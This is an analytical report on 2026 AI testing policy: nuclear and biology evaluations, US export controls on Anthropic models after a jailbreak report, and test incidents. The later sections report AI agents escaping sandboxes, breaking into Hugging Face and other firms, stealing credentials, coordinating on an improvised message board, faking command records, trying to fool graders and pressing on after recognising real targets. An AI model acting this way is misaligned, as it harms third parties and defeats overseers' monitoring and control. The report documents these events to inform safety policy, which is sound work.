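Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the exercise was worthwhile. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her view that the promise of protection is "security theater". She argues that if Claude's training data never contained nuclear secrets, a classifier has none to protect. The *Progressive* case weakens this argument, because the government's concern there was a new combination of public facts, and language models are good at combining facts. Khlaaf's criticism would be easier to assess if NNSA published even a one-line finding on whether Claude had ever come close to producing nuclear secrets.

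### The arrangement in 2026

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced a comparable programme to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge. OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, but letting officials use them is different from having weapons scientists red-team them.

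A dispute over military uses of Claude then put Anthropic's own arrangement in doubt. The company refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving them six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). In March, an NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It isn't publicly clear whether the nuclear tests continued after that review. The dispute was unrelated to the quality of the tests, but because the arrangement was voluntary, Anthropic had no obvious way to insist that they continue.

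Nuclear risk has also become less prominent in Anthropic's publications. Its earlier safety policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 version, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. The new policy took effect three days before the federal order, so the order can't explain the change. Anthropic may consider the nuclear risk smaller because building a bomb also requires material that is very hard to get.

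In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud built with Amazon Web Services for Secret-level Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Facilities like this could make future tests easier to host, but a developer would still need NNSA's agreement to use them.

### Biology and the trial with novices

Most biological knowledge is unclassified, and biology has no equivalent of the born secret doctrine. University scientists can write questions about laboratory work, grade the models' answers and publish the scores. The best models beat experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But a written test can't show whether a beginner could follow the advice with real equipment, and trying to make a weapon to find out would be illegal and dangerous.

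*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) used substitute tasks to measure relevant skills without asking anyone to make a weapon. The researchers recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used independent adjudicators. They also fixed their statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

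Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The trial therefore found no benefit on this measure, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled a novice's small chance of finishing.

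The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though the data are consistent with either.

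The trial's tasks didn't cover choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, producing enough of it or spreading it, all of which an attacker would also have to do. Its participants were novices, so the results don't measure how much a model helps either group covered by Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and the higher one concerns well-resourced teams that could use a model in place of world-leading specialists. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and are unlikely to change its assessment.

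### Secrecy against publication

Biologists can read how Hong and colleagues ran their trial, dispute its choice of tasks and repeat it with newer models. Outsiders can't do the same with the nuclear tests because they have no access to NNSA's questions, its grading of Claude's answers or the list behind the classifier. NNSA wrote the list and then judged whether the classifier applied it correctly, so both sides could have missed a gap in the list.

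Publishing everything would be worse. An attacker could learn from the indicators which phrases to avoid, and from the test questions which problems weapons scientists consider important. Graded answers would be the most dangerous, because they would confirm which of a model's claims are true. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data, which makes the test less useful even to people with good intentions.

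Much of the information outsiders need to judge these tests isn't dangerous. NNSA and a developer could publish how many experts took part, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and whether the safeguards were on. They could also report whether the model ever gave serious help, without revealing the prompts. A second team at a national laboratory could test the classifier with its own secret prompts and publish only the error rates. The public would still have to trust people with clearances, but some of them would be people who hadn't built the classifier.

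These measures would mainly help large companies that already have contacts in Washington. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use too, with priority for open models and for AI systems that can do research on their own. They also question whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest putting more effort into the later stages of developing a weapon. Controls on nuclear material would work even if a model's output had already revealed the design. But they don't help a small developer that gets a worrying answer from its own model and needs to know whom to call and whether it may keep the answer in the meantime.

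## The US export-control order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It did so after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of one of them. Under export-control law, a tester's nationality can determine which models she may use, much as her security clearance determines what she may know under nuclear secrecy law.

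### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

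A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order directs federal agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also agree on "trusted partners" who get the model early. Participation is voluntary, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) adds that the order explicitly avoids a licensing regime. Anthropic already had a pre-release testing agreement with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

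The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of the report and called Anthropic on 12 June, but the two sides describe the calls differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says the company did not take the request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

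At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, describes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

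Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

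On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four:

- to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests;
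- to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research;
- to work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say whether Commerce made the four commitments a formal condition, or what would happen if the company broke one. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government over which other domestic and international partners could have access to Mythos 5.

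### Deemed exports and the "is informed" letter

The Export Administration Regulations control physical goods and "technology", which covers information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco can therefore need a licence to read a file that her American colleague can open without one. She wouldn't need a licence if she had a green card, because the rule exempts lawful permanent residents.

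Companies can normally look up which items need an export licence. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can also privately inform a single company that it now needs one. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

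Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the export-control regulations that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

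Both legal bases for the order have problems. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. The military intelligence rule applies only to named countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but they call a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

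### Was access to the model an export?

The more basic difficulty is that Fable 5 users receive only answers, while the model's weights, code and architecture stay with the provider. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and companies have relied on this advice since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

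Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in support of this view, in which BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. This weakens one argument the government might make, that foreign companies could copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

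Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government has a plausible case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that some answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use software for cyberattacks. Users clearly do receive such answers. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, so it also covered ordinary requests, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

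Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat model weights as the clearest example of controlled technology, but controlling weights also does the most damage to testing, because the Anthropic staff who work directly with them include white-box testers. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend legally and would have left Fable 5 online for the public, but it would still have barred foreign staff from inspecting the model's internals. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government.

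No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so a judge may never need to decide that question.

### What the order did to testing

The table shows who could lawfully use the models at each stage.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
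|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers, and no foreign staff without a licence | No customers, and no foreign staff without a licence |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers, and no foreign staff without a licence | Approved organisations and Anthropic's staff, including foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

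Anthropic confirmed that the order covered its foreign employees, who therefore lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days unless Commerce licensed them individually. Anthropic did not say how many employees were affected, and no public record shows how many were safety researchers, which teams they belonged to, or which experiments they had to stop.

Lutnick first restored foreign researchers' access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. From 26 June they could again use it to study what the underlying model could do. They still needed a licence for Fable 5, whose safeguards were the subject of the dispute. If Anthropic followed the letter's wording, foreign researchers without a licence could not test whether the new classifier stopped Amazon's technique on Fable 5 itself.

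The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order applied to it as a foreign government body and had no exception for evaluators, but no public record shows whether AISI still had access on 12 June, lost it, or received a licence. The exemption of 26 June probably didn't cover AISI, because Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 despite the restriction to US organisations, but doesn't date the permission.

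Other foreign evaluators are no better documented. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The June order may have delayed those talks, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

Independent researchers who tested Fable 5 through ordinary accounts lost all access to it, whatever their nationality. The public had been able to look for flaws in the safeguards for three days. For more than two weeks after that, only a small circle of people could do so. This protected the public from any undiscovered jailbreaks during that time, but it also delayed their discovery.

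Some testing continued. CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government, and ran the reported tasks on other models.

A developer could prepare for a similar order with a technology control plan, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends and which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may handle controlled technology and under what conditions, so that most foreign staff can keep working and only a few narrow tasks need a licence. It would help if a future order covered only the model weights, but it would have done little on 12 June, when Commerce required a licence for any access.

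Evaluation firms and universities would also need to prepare. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig point out in the National Law Review that a company can give foreign staff access indirectly, for example when an internal tool automatically sends their requests to a controlled model. An American laboratory that tests models with a program that calls the API would have to know the nationality of everyone who can run it.

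The order may also affect who works at US laboratories. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in Fortune (2026) that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. There is no public evidence yet that they have. An 18-day restriction seems unlikely to make many researchers leave by itself, but someone choosing between jobs in San Francisco and London could reasonably worry about another restriction.

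### How serious was the flaw?

The government argues that Anthropic's safeguards failed in their main purpose. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone with an account could have used a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

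Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The vulnerabilities Fable 5 found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code.

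Anthropic also said that its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had never claimed that the model would resist every attack, and suspects that no developer can currently achieve this. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the rest through monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

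The thousands of hours of testing are hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts. Without it, outsiders can't use the 3/n rule to work out which failure rates the testing excluded. Amazon's result is consistent with that testing, since a team can spend years failing to find a universal jailbreak while narrow ones remain.

The comparison with other models is better evidence, but it shows only that weaker models could also produce Amazon's examples, not that the technique fails on harder tasks. To settle the matter, someone would have to test Amazon's technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find, then publish the success rate. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, while the officials claimed that it unlocked all such abilities. Neither side has released a test that would let outsiders decide.

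On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing than the government's. The company named the models it tested and described what they did, whereas the government published no technical findings. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and when a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team was asking the questions any normal defender would ask.

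Most of this support comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and even strong safeguards can have a serious weakness. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If it misses 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which matters more than the block rate.

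The fix, a new classifier, also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. More than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives had signed an open letter against the export controls, The Stack reports. Critics argued in part that the order took the best models away from defenders. An overcautious classifier also limits defenders' use of these models, though to a lesser extent.

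### Does a shutdown discourage people from reporting flaws?

After Amazon found a flaw and the government heard about it, Anthropic lost its newest product for 18 days. A developer could conclude from this that it should let fewer people test its models.

If the government withdrew a model whenever it received a report of a narrow jailbreak, developers would have an incentive to limit outside testing. Suppose each outside team independently has a 20% chance of finding such a jailbreak in a new model. A developer that invites one team would face a 20% risk of a shutdown, while a developer that invites six would face a risk of 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The more careful developer would be far more likely to lose its product, even though its model was no more dangerous.

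Testers could also become more reluctant to report what they find. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so its report hurt its own business. A smaller company that had built its product on Fable 5 might have kept quiet. Independent researchers already risk losing their accounts when they jailbreak a model, and some would hesitate to report a jailbreak if hundreds of millions of people would lose access as a result.

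Developers might also publish less about what their models can do. In the newsletter essay *The Kill Switch*, Scenarica rates this the most likely outcome, with a probability of 35%. This is one little-known author's forecast, and there is no evidence so far that any developer has cut back its disclosures because of the order.

Defenders of the order reasonably argue that reporting a flaw is pointless if nothing happens afterwards, and that a model that gives strangers the abilities of an expert hacker should come offline until it is fixed. They compare this to aviation, where regulators sometimes ground aircraft without being thought to discourage safety reports. The officials also say they acted because of Anthropic's response rather than the jailbreak. If so, other developers have a reason to respond quickly and fix the problem, which would make reports more useful.

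That reply works only if developers know which flaws justify a shutdown and have a fair chance to fix them first. Here the government published no threshold, by one account set a 90-minute deadline, and did not restrict other models that could reportedly do the same things. When the rule is this unclear, a developer can't tell what response would protect it, but it can reduce its risk by having fewer flaws on record. The concern about reporting is therefore justified, although the danger comes from the unpredictability of the sanction rather than the power to withdraw a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

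Anthropic has responded publicly by inviting more reports. It opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promised to monitor its most important reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic did not mention a safe harbour for people who submit reports in its announcements.

Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has also drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers would score four things:

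- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the score is 0 and the review ends. Reviewers may raise the overall rating if they think the sum understates the risk, but they may not lower it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably rate 0.

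A shared scale would give a government a better basis for action than a phone call and tell developers roughly what to expect. One weakness of the draft is that it measures danger against whatever other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that reveals it today rates 0 because every scanner can detect it. This is sensible for a flaw that people have had years to fix. But if several developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, each could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the others already offer. An independent body should set the baseline, since the companies that wrote the scale also make the models it would apply to.

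### Rules since the order

The government has not adopted a general rule on when it may withdraw a model over a jailbreak. It still relies on the voluntary framework in the June executive order, with export controls as a fallback. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer ignored that framework, which makes it harder to call participation voluntary.

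By late June, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its initial release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and, according to Axios, described the government's reviews as unsustainable.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse required by the executive order. Led by the Treasury, it helps agencies and companies find and fix vulnerabilities discovered by AI. Later that month the White House reportedly sent AI developers a draft of the voluntary standards for new models, but the public had not seen it by the end of July. Officials were also considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry polices itself.

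In Congress, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, along with voluntary reporting of safety incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. As Lau and colleagues summarise them, neither bill would settle whether a foreign researcher may keep examining a model after the government has restricted it, which is the question the June order raised for testers. An exemption for vetted safety staff and evaluators would be a modest addition to either bill. Commerce could also include one in any future letter, as it eventually did for Anthropic's foreign employees and Mythos 5.

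## The 2026 test break-ins and the case for and against limiting internal testing

A developer doesn't need permission to attack its own model on its own computers, so internal testing was long the least restricted kind of red-teaming. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic found that models under test had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies then stopped some of their tests and training.

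### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write a working attack on vulnerable software. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

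OpenAI wanted to find out the most the models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

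The agents escaped through flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

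Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a separate attack by its agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI announced this a day later.

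OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

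### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

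Many of these agents had a task that nobody could complete as instructed, and agents in that position looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Moving the answers somewhere safer would help prevent similar incidents only if the agents were looking for the answers.

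The reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which agents had faked the record of a command or its result. These were small experiments, and the monitors may read a different record. OpenAI should explain which record the monitors read, because it now relies on monitoring to prevent another escape.

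Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and their review didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or security response. Their figures for how many agents took part are fairly reliable because they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

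### Anthropic's breaches and other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

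- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it realised that the company was real, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
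- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models still had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public products. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of revealing the problem. Four of the six runs used the same scenario, so the risk was very uneven across scenarios. Someone who checked that scenario's target name and network connection could have found the fault without running the model.

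The UK's AISI reported another incident on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a cybersecurity test, again with the cyber safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. No sandbox failed in this case, because AISI had intended the model to be online.

In October it emerged that Anthropic's models had also caused trouble outside hacking tests. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios and Anadolu, reports that a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August and one more in May. The department processed none of them, but a model can misuse a public form without breaking into anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to police during testing.

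Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July it called the three breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, with the test set-up more at fault than the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also blames the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

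### What the developers stopped

The pauses covered training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with the same tools and internet connections as in a test, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The table lists the main restrictions of July and August.

| Start | Developer | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | ExploitGym, and research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | OpenAI cleared other runs one at a time; many involving its next model, Astra, were still paused on 18 August |
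| 23 July | Anthropic | All cyber evaluations | Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, external ones by 31 August |
| 25 July | OpenAI | All training and use of the research model behind the attack, and of models derived from it | Any restart needs approval for each use |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Most had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments had not |
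| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for these steps. Early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to new, more secure environments.

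Anthropic also placed conditions on outside testers. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

- run the test in a sealed sandbox without internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision;
- confirm that each task has a solution;
- tell the model what it may not do, instead of telling it what is impossible;
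- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

Tests that need the internet require a separate arrangement with Anthropic. The conditions don't apply to people who test the public products with safeguards on, so an independent researcher looking for jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is unaffected.

Most of these conditions are a small burden on testers compared with what they prevent. But requiring every task to have a solution may exclude useful work. A tester who wants to know whether a model can find flaws that no human has found can't confirm beforehand that the software contains one. She could partly make up for this by planting a flaw herself, but the model's success would then show only that it can find the kind of flaw she thought of.

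### The case for limits

The first argument for limits is that a developer has no right to put strangers' systems at risk, however useful the results. A hired security team needs the owner's permission before it attacks a system. Hugging Face never gave OpenAI permission, and the security company that scanned Claude's package had no part in Anthropic's test.

Developers can reply that the damage was modest and the mistakes were avoidable. That reply works better for Anthropic's three breaches, where someone had left an internet connection open, than for OpenAI's. OpenAI had found and closed the hole and restarted its tests, but the agents got out again through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A developer can't be sure that its sandbox has no unknown flaws if the model is good at finding them, so it should rely less on having fixed the last escape as its models become more capable.

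Supporters of limits can also argue that elicitation creates the behaviour it is meant to measure. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, a lot of time and no classifiers. It found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. Much of what happened in July therefore depended on how OpenAI set up the test.

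But training had already encouraged the behaviour before the test. The research model had been rewarded for solving tasks by tampering with its surroundings, and it did so more often as training went on. Anthropic demonstrated the effect by training a model on 80 of the company's own practice environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Banning the tests would not remove this cause. Training runs would also continue, and OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training, in May.

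The last argument for limits is that a successful hacking test produces working attacks, and sometimes stolen credentials, which can leak. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and attack code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. A human intruder could have found them too. The July agents also copied private data from Hugging Face into public datasets, including a file from another hacking benchmark, though they had encrypted it. There is no public evidence that criminals obtained any of this material. The risk justifies deleting attack code promptly and restricting who can read the results, but it is a weak reason not to run the test.

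### The case against limits

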